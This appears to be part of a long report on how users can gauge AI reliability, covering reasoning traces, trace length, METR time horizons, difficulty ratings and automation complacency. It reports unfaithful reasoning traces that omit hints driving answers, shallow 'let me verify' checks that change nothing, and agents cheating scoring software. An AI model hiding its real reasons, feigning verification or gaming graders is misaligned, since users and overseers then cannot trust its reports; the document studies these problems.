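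If the user instead asks "How did you get that?", the model writes a new explanation when it already has the answer. This explanation can be a good argument for the answer, and the user can check it like any other argument. But it is a poor guide to whether the model had trouble, because it can be tidy even if the original reasoning trace was messy.

Experiments on readers have mostly used short, clean, step-by-step solutions, which resemble explanations much more than raw traces. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) say explicitly that they study the form in which a product presents reasoning and don't assume that it records how the model reached its answer.

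### Can readers find the bad step?

The way reasoning is presented can make a large difference. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed answers from 125 students at two American universities, who each checked ten solutions to school word problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. One group read ordinary text. The others used one of three interactive versions, which gave each quantity its own colour and kept a summary of the problem in view.

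Students who read the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Students who used the best interactive version, a diagram of how each quantity fed into the next, scored 85.6% and 85.2%. They also took slightly less time per solution, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The first pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, since a student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%. The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because students can't locate an error just by assuming every solution is wrong.

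But more structure doesn't always help. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and presented the solutions in six formats. Fifty people looked for planted errors and later chose the format they liked best.

| Format | Preferred by | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
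| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. A plan at the top may make a solution look well organised without making any single step easier to check. The figures are rough, since each format received at most 50 judgements. They may also overstate how well users would find errors, because the readers saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, and could compare them, while a user normally has only one version.

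Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used real model errors. Eighty people each checked four solutions to school word problems, two right and two wrong, written by Llama 3.3, an open model. Some read ordinary step-by-step text. Others read self-contained steps labelled as facts, assumptions or results, and could click on a step to highlight the ones it depended on.

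People rated the restructured version as more useful (5.83 out of 7, compared with 5.43) and easier to use. But they judged only 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Llama got about 95% of such problems right, so its wrong solutions came from the few problems that were hard for the model, and evidently hard for the readers too.

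The results may conflict partly because the formats differed in length. Zhou and colleagues' interactive versions kept the original steps and made it easier to compare each number with the problem. Schröppel's format made the model's output about three times as long, partly because of the labels and partly because each step had to repeat its context. A format may help readers if it makes each check quicker, but a more elaborate layout can make checking slower.

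Software can do some of the searching for errors. ReasonDiag, a tool built by Chen and colleagues, splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to work out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It looks up factual claims on the web and translates logical steps into formulas that a solver can test. On 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, it flagged 80% of the erroneous sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong caught 66% of the erroneous sentences, and 43% of its flags were correct. Many of ReasonDiag's false alarms came from one mistaken flag near the start, which spread to everything that relied on that sentence.

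A user for whom missing an error would have serious consequences might accept seven false alarms in every ten warnings. Sixteen people who tried the tool gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't show that they found more errors than they would have by reading the text. Ratings like these are weak evidence that a tool helps, since Schröppel's readers preferred a format that didn't help them.

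The traces in that test averaged about 156 sentences. The solutions in the three reader experiments were far shorter, and readers who doubted a solution could have solved most of the problems from scratch. So the experiments support showing steps for work that readers could almost have done alone. The mathematics student with a thesis lemma, by contrast, may need specialist knowledge to judge a single step.

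### Does a longer trace mean a harder problem?

A user who can't follow the steps can still see how many there are, or how long the model took. It is natural to treat length as a measure of effort, and effort as a sign that the problem was hard for the model. If that were right, length would indicate difficulty without any extra measurement.

Palod and colleagues tested the idea on mazes, where they could measure difficulty exactly. They defined a maze's difficulty as the number of operations that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to find a shortest path. They trained a small language model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data included a record of the squares A* considered in each maze, and the model learned to write a similar record before giving its route.

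On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid route 80% of the time, and its traces tended to be longer when A* needed more operations. That relationship disappeared on mazes built by a different method. The model solved five of 100 trivial grids with no walls, and on some of them it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

An empty grid is easy for a person, but it was unlike anything in the model's training data. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that the apparent link with difficulty comes from approximate recall. This is a reasonable interpretation of their experiment, but it is harder to extend to commercial models. Those learn from a huge variety of problems and from rewards for correct answers, whereas the model in the experiment learned to imitate a single algorithm. The experiment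 shows that trace length can fail to match difficulty, but not how often this happens in a product.

In other settings, longer traces do accompany harder problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) gave a reasoning model a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The length of its traces increased linearly with the complexity of the plan. In the traces, the model listed the blocks in the way of each target block and dealt with them one after another, so a plan with more obstacles took more text.

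Even where length tracks difficulty, a user mainly wants to know whether the answer is right. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how length relates to correctness in three small Qwen3 models, using school and competition mathematics. They had each model answer every question many times and sorted the questions by how often the model answered correctly. They then compared the length of each attempt with the average length of the correct attempts at the same question.

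The length of the reasoning trace mattered mainly on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest when the trace was about as long as a typical correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when traces were longer or shorter than that. Length made little difference on easy questions, which the models got right at almost any length, or on the hardest ones, which they got right at most a quarter of the time however much they wrote.

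Those middle questions are at the limit of the model's capability, where users most need a warning. But the signal is hard to use, because an attempt is suspicious if it is unusually long or short *for that question*, and a user with one answer doesn't know what length is usual. Someone who ran the same question ten times could find out roughly, but comparing the ten answers would probably be more informative than comparing their lengths.

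Extra length can also be padding. When He and colleagues rewarded a model for longer traces, the later increases in length came with more repetitive reasoning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, classified 277,534 steps from mathematical traces and found that long traces contained many steps that were probably unnecessary. After reaching an answer, models often wrote that they would double-check it, but these checks were mostly shallow and rarely led to a real revision. The phrase "let me verify this" is therefore not reliable evidence that the model has checked its answer.

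Prompting could partly correct the shallow checks. When the researchers prompted for fuller reflection in 62 cases where self-correction had failed, self-correction succeeded in 43. The classification itself calls for some caution, because people labelled fewer than 10,000 of the steps and a language model labelled the rest. The model's labels matched the experts' well overall, but less well on some rare kinds of reflection.

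### Shorter traces on harder puzzles

The best-known study of trace length is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step, running each puzzle 25 times at each size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

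On the easiest puzzles, models without a reasoning trace did at least as well as reasoning models. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both. Traces grew longer with difficulty at first, but they shortened as the puzzles neared the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their output limits. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

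If reasoning traces lengthen as puzzles get harder but shorten again when puzzles become far too hard, a trace of a given length could come from a moderately hard puzzle the model can solve or from a much harder one where it stopped early with a wrong answer. A user who took a shorter trace as a sign of an easier problem would then trust the model more as the puzzles moved further beyond its ability.

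Lawsen (2025) soon replied to the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and argued that the design of the tests caused the collapse. The models had to write out every move, at about ten tokens each. A 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that the Claude and DeepSeek models had. Some models also cut the list short on purpose. One wrote that the pattern continued, "but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

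Lawsen then asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. He ran only a few trials. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model can produce it without being able to carry out the moves.

The output limit can't explain the main result. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, and a full solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. His revised explanation is that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. That may be part of the reason, but it still means that a model can cut its work short without having run out of room, which is what matters to a user.

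His other objection is correct. In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple still counted failures on these versions against the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the test with only solvable versions, and reasoning models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs, which require a boat with at least four seats. But on the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work through the solution in stages.

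Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing even with three pairs and a two-seat boat, a version that can be solved in only 11 moves, so the impossible versions don't account for every failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that worked examples of this puzzle are rare on the web. If so, Palod and colleagues' point about familiarity applies here too, and the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model.

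A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly as a puzzle gets harder, even if its method still works. Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99.5% of the time, however many disks there are, and never corrects a mistake. Five disks take 31 moves, so its chance of a perfect solution is $0.995^{31}$, or 86%. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance falls to 53% with seven disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten.

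*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports an explanation of this kind. In its tests, models had to give the first part of a ten-disk solution, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves increased, in a pattern consistent with small random errors building up. This would also explain why the models in Apple's tests did no better when the prompt included the solution method. They may already have had the right method but made mistakes in carrying it out.

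Random slips don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12, or why traces got shorter. But they do give users a practical reason to be suspicious of long chains of exact steps, even if every step looks easy.

Accuracy can also drop abruptly outside puzzles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, scored logic problems by the number of premises, the operators in them and the length of the argument. Accuracy stayed fairly steady over a range of scores and then fell sharply, eventually to about the level of guessing. They tested mostly small models, so the drop probably comes at a different score for the best current models.

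The same goes for the difficulty at which models collapsed in Apple's study. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models might be running into fundamental barriers, but progress since then, on First Proof for example, has made that hard to believe. Better models have moved the limit a long way. The study also found that reasoning traces get shorter near the limit, and stronger results in mathematics don't refute that. To find out whether it still holds, researchers would have to make the problems harder until current models fail and record trace length along the way.

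### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

A trace can be readable and correct in every step yet leave out what determined the answer. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the factors that led the model to its answer, and they usually test this with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

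Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used a subtler hint in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranging the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. Models became more likely to choose A on the next question and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Reasoning models did somewhat better, but in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

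Whether the trace shows how the model really reached its answer matters more for some tasks than for others. If the trace contains a complete proof, a student can check the proof without knowing whether the model found the result that way. But suppose a manager asks which of two suppliers to choose and mentions in passing which one the boss prefers. The trace may list sensible considerations about price and delivery that could have supported either choice. The manager can confirm that they are all true and still not learn that the boss's preference decided the answer.

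Nor is a short trace a sign of shallow work, since newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

Trace length is therefore of some use to users when they compare traces from one model, at one setting, on one kind of problem. If a model usually handles a textbook theorem in a few paragraphs but this time writes pages, the problem may be harder for it than it looks, and the answer is worth checking. A trace of ordinary length is no reason to skip the check, because the problem may have been easy for the model, or the model may have stopped too soon or done most of its reasoning outside the visible trace. Length is even less informative for comparing two companies' products, particularly when one shows the whole trace and the other a summary.

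## The case for judging the task before the answer

A stated confidence percentage, a reasoning trace and the length of that trace all come from the model that wrote the answer, so whatever made the answer wrong may distort them too. A record of how often the model succeeds on similar tasks avoids this problem because it exists before the answer does and the answer's wording can't change it.

Such a record matters most when right and wrong answers look alike. Suppose 95% of a model's correct proofs look convincing to the mathematics student, and so do 80% of its wrong ones. If the model proves half of all comparable lemmas correctly, the chance that a convincing proof of the thesis lemma is correct is

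$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.80} \approx 0.54.$$

If the AI proves 98% of textbook theorems correctly, the same calculation gives a 98.3% chance that a convincing proof of one is correct. The student learned very little from how the proofs looked, and almost all of the difference between 54% and 98% comes from the AI's record on each kind of problem.

To use a record, the student has to know which past tasks were about as hard for the model as the lemma is. Researchers estimate difficulty from how long a task takes a person, which models have solved it, or what abilities it requires. They also use classifiers trained on past results.

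### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It proposed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. Software scores the agent's attempts, and people review any in which the agent seems to have cheated the scoring software.

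Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success $p$ for a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -b\,\log_2\frac{t}{h}.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which falls by $b$ each time the task doubles in length. When $t = h$, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon.

For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope $b$ of 0.7, each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success, since $e^{-0.7}$ is about a half.

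| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person four hours, a quarter of the headline figure. It succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of a little under two hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. If checking is worthwhile whenever the success rate is below 90%, as in the earlier example with costs of 20 and 200, the user should check anything that would take a person more than two hours, even though the model has a "16-hour horizon". The gap between the 50% and 80% lengths can be wider in practice. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of more than five.

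The best public models now have horizons of more than 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. They found that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the slope in the example applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, the model would complete seven-hour tasks about 80% of the time and three-hour tasks about 90% of the time.

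### One scale for models and questions

A person's time is an indirect measure of how hard something is for a machine. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty from who gets each question right. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each AI system has an ability $a$, each question has a difficulty $d$, and

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d.$$

A system with ability 2 has a 50% chance of solving a question of difficulty 2, a 73% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties from a table of which systems solved which questions, choosing the values whose predicted chances best fit the table. A question that only the strongest systems solve gets a high difficulty, even if it looks easy to a person.

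This doesn't yet help someone with a new question, because no system has attempted it. The user needs a sign of difficulty they can observe in advance, and one candidate is how long the task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests this by fitting an item-response model to METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for these systems mostly rose in proportion to the logarithm of human time, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

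That flat stretch matters little for today's models, because tasks that short are far below their horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect a straight line beyond the lengths measured so far. If there is another flat stretch among tasks that take a person several days, a user would learn little from knowing that one such task is three times as long as another.

A model with a 50% success rate might succeed in half of its attempts at every task, or it might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest. METR's data are somewhere in between. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Across all 26 systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases,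 compared with about 60% expected under the standard curve with independent attempts.

So a user whose task is at the horizon shouldn't treat each attempt as a new coin toss. If the model always fails on that task, asking again won't help, and the task's length doesn't show whether this is the case. Among tasks of equal length, the time horizon works like display A in the earlier example, which showed the same 80% for every answer. It can help the user decide whether to check, but not which answers to check first.

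### Rating what a task demands

Two tasks of the same length can be hard for different reasons. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales. They call the set of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is (atypicality) and how much work it contains (volume).

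Each scale starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, and has no upper limit, though the rubrics group levels 5 and above together. Example questions define the levels. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

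Predicting whether a model will succeed on a new question requires two profiles. A language model applies the rubrics to the question to produce its demand profile. The model under test answers the 16,108 questions in the collection, and its ability profile is derived from how its success falls as demand rises on each scale. If there were only four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4. The user would also know why, and could perhaps break the task up or supply what the model lacks.

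An average score doesn't show how likely a model is to solve a particular problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a school mathematics contest, but that figure doesn't separate its accuracy on the easiest problems from its accuracy on the hardest.

In tests on 15 models, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the demand ratings. It predicted success on individual questions better than predictors that worked directly from the question's text, most clearly on tasks and benchmarks missing from its training data. That is encouraging for ordinary users, whose questions aren't in any benchmark. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and every new model needs its own profile.

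The volume scale deals with a mistake users can easily make. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the parts don't depend on each other. The model in the earlier table has a 94% chance of success on each one-hour task. If a user puts ten of them in one request and the failures are independent, the chance that the whole reply is right is only about 55%.

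### Predictors trained on past results

ADeLe's predictor is what researchers call an assessor. Developers train an assessor on graded past answers, as they do the classifiers that estimate confidence in a finished answer. But an assessor reads only the question, so it can estimate the model's chance of success before the model writes anything.

A developer with access to the network can instead train a linear probe to estimate difficulty from the activations after the model has read the question but before it begins its answer. Polished prose can't skew this estimate because the model hasn't written anything yet. But probes can do poorly on new kinds of question, as happened with the one that Damani and colleagues trained on finished answers. Anyone who wants to rely on a probe should first test it on questions like their own.

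Both methods need a supply of marked answers. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tried to do without them. They collected 2,290 published test results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test that left out its name and all scores. GPT-5 then predicted the score from the description. Its predictions were off by about 15 points on average, and they were no worse for results published after its training data ended. Guessing the overall average every time would have given an average error of 21 to 23 points. Seven PhD students in a small pilot did only slightly better than this baseline.

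An error of 15 points is too large for a user who needs to know whether the success rate is above or below 90%. GPT-5 was better at ranking two parts of the same test by difficulty. It predicted which would have the lower score much more often than chance, particularly when the difference was large. A description of two jobs may therefore be enough to decide which one needs more checking.

Someone with many cases of the same kind can learn more by running the model on them, even without knowing any of the right answers. Ren and colleagues did this with predictions such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, measuring how widely a model's predicted probabilities were spread. If a model gives every patient about the same risk, it probably can't distinguish between them. GPT-4o-mini's predictions had an average AUROC of 0.72 across all tasks, but 0.84 on tasks where its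 probabilities were widely spread (a standard deviation of at least 0.4).

The spread of the model's predictions was a better guide to its performance than its own estimate of how well it would do, but some widely spread predictions were still bad. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, and they also advise testing on cases with known answers when the stakes are high.

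### When similar tasks aren't similar enough

Outside software, task length may be a much weaker predictor of whether a model will succeed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers from people with experience of the work. The tasks came from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, and 41 models attempted them. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

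Overall, 60% of answers succeeded, and making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. For the leading models of mid-2024, the fitted success rate fell from 67% for tasks of about six minutes to 44% for tasks of about five days. In the software example above, it fell from 94% for one-hour tasks to 20% for 64-hour tasks.

Mertens and colleagues looked for an error that could explain the difference. They re-estimated the slope from METR's original data and found it four times as steep as their own. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changed this. Errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the whole gap. They think a more important reason is that most of METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much office work doesn't.

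The survey may still overstate how well models do long jobs. The prompt contained all the necessary information, and the answer could be no longer than 700 words, so a "five-day task" left out much of the work that would normally take five days. Even so, a user in one of these occupations can't assume that a short task is safe, because length had no detectable effect on success in about half of the job families. Legal answers succeeded 50% of the time, the lowest rate of any family, with no sign that shorter tasks went better. Knowing the field doesn't help much in predicting whether an answer will be good either, since success rates ranged only from 50% to 69% across families.

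In the study by Ren and colleagues, the dataset explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance, partly because some outcomes are close to random and nobody can predict them. When the researchers divided the model's scores by those of a conventional system trained on labelled data, the figure rose to 53%, so models evidently have stronger and weaker subjects. But the 19% figure is the relevant one for most users, because a prediction is equally unsafe to use whether the model is bad at the task or the outcome is unpredictable.

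Even in software, estimates of how long tasks take people are rough. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions and found that the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. The horizons were much less stable, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The stable trend is reassuring for someone studying the pace of progress, but less so for someone deciding whether to check a four-hour task, who needs an accurate horizon.

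Users can also misjudge the length of their own tasks. METR's times come from people who are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows a program well might need four hours to fix a bug that would take a newcomer 16. In the worked example, the model has a 50% chance of fixing that bug, but a user who went by their own four hours would expect 80%.

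### Tidy tests and real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and results that software can score, but real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten preferences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates were substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when software scored it.

The November update included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks like these too, but a 27-hour horizon is little help in deciding how far to trust a model's advice on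 which research project to pursue.

OpenAI published figures from its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of what METR measured for the best public models, though the models and the mix of tasks differ.

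The gap seems to be even wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task lengths that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Naam got the benchmark figures by converting scores on a general index of AI capability into task lengths, which adds uncertainty.

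Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam's article discusses. This would affect the 80% figure much more than the 50% one. If a fifth of the tasks people hand over can't be done as described, even a perfect agent can complete only 80% of the total. The comparison may therefore understate the models' ability, but it is still useful to users, who will sometimes hand over an impossible task without knowing it and get back something that looks finished.

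### How quickly a record goes out of date

In January 2026, AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, used Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes to explain the idea. Within the year, the best public models had reached 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the slope stays at 0.7, the best available model's success rate on a given task will rise from 50% today to 67% in 3.6 months and about 91% in a year. Anyone still using the old figure would check far more than they need to.

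Test sets also become too easy as models improve. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or more. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do.

People who follow AI closely have trouble keeping up with its progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, reports that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The researcher concluded that by the end of the year, agents would probably no longer fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. In November, METR reported a figure of 27 hours on a new set of tasks, only just past that mark.

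Old records mostly lead to undertrust, because newer models tend to be better. Reading about the best model and then using a cheaper one leads to overtrust. METR also doesn't test every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, so many users have no figure for the model they use.

### Keeping a test set of your own

A user who repeatedly does the same kind of work can build a better record than any of these. This requires a collection of their past tasks, with answers they have since confirmed. The mathematics student could use lemmas from earlier chapters whose proofs their supervisor has checked, and some plausible statements that turned out to be false. Published results are less suitable because their proofs may be in the model's training data.

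The tasks should closely match the intended use. Given how much results varied within the datasets of Ren and colleagues, a test on "medicine" or "my thesis topic" is too broad. Within the chosen kind of work, it helps to vary the tasks. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings like ADeLe's to choose small subsets of large benchmarks, and a user can do something similar informally by picking tasks that are hard for different reasons. Trying 20 tasks once each is also better than trying five tasks four times each, because repeated attempts at one task usually have the same outcome.

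It takes fewer test tasks to rule out a bad model than to confirm a good one. If the model gets 14 of 20 tasks right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 48% to 85%. A user who needs a 90% success rate can stop testing and check every answer. If the model gets 18 right, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, and the user still doesn't know whether it meets the standard. It would take about 30 right answers with no mistakes to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 90%.

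Most people won't set aside 30 tasks for this, but they can add to the record whenever they check an answer by writing down the kind of task and the result. They will probably check the answers that look suspicious, which would make the model look worse than it is. Checking a few more at random corrects for this. When a new version of the model comes out, they can rerun the saved tasks and replace the ones that every recent version gets right with harder ones.

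## The case for changing how people work with automation

A user may know how often a model succeeds on a kind of task and still not act on that knowledge. They have other work to do, the last 30 answers were fine, and checking this one would take 20 minutes. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, see overtrust as a predictable result of asking someone to supervise a system that usually works. On this view, telling people to be careful does little, and changing what the system shows them and what work it leaves to them is better.

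### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described what happens when engineers automate an industrial plant but keep a human operator. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator gets whatever the designer couldn't figure out how to automate. That usually leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

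After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

When something goes wrong and an operator has to take over from the automation, they need more skill than usual, but those skills fade without practice. They also need a sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that sense, but someone who steps in when an alarm sounds has not had time to do so.

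Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator asked to check them has no sound basis for choosing which to accept. Anyone who asks a model for a proof they couldn't have written is in much the same position.

The mathematics student with the thesis lemma may also lose practice. If a model proves all the routine lemmas, the student spends less time on the work that would have taught them to find a gap in the hard one. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Most of today's experts likewise learned their fields before they had AI.

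Some of Bainbridge's argument applies less well to AI answers. A plant operator may have seconds to respond, whereas the student may have a week, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

She recommended using automatic alarms for monitoring and designing systems to fail obviously. Operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they have to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. *Ironies* also concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

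Nearly 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed cases from three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Misuse and disuse

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. Their third term, *abuse*, describes designers and managers automating a function without considering how this will affect the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may stem from a designer's or manager's decision.

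Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 readings, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off on 1% of normal readings. In 100,000 readings, the 100 faults set off 99 alarms and the 99,900 normal readings set off 999. Only about 9% of the alarms are real, so operators who learn to ignore them will usually be right but will also ignore the real faults.

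Warnings on AI answers could have the same problem. If a warning system's false alarm rate stays fixed as models improve and make fewer errors, a growing share of its warnings will be false.

### What a reliable aid does to attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people work on a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

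After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently with either system. Complacency required both a constant system and competing work, and most people who use AI at work have plenty of other work to do. The results for monitoring alone don't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions were short and failures were probably far more frequent than in a real plant.

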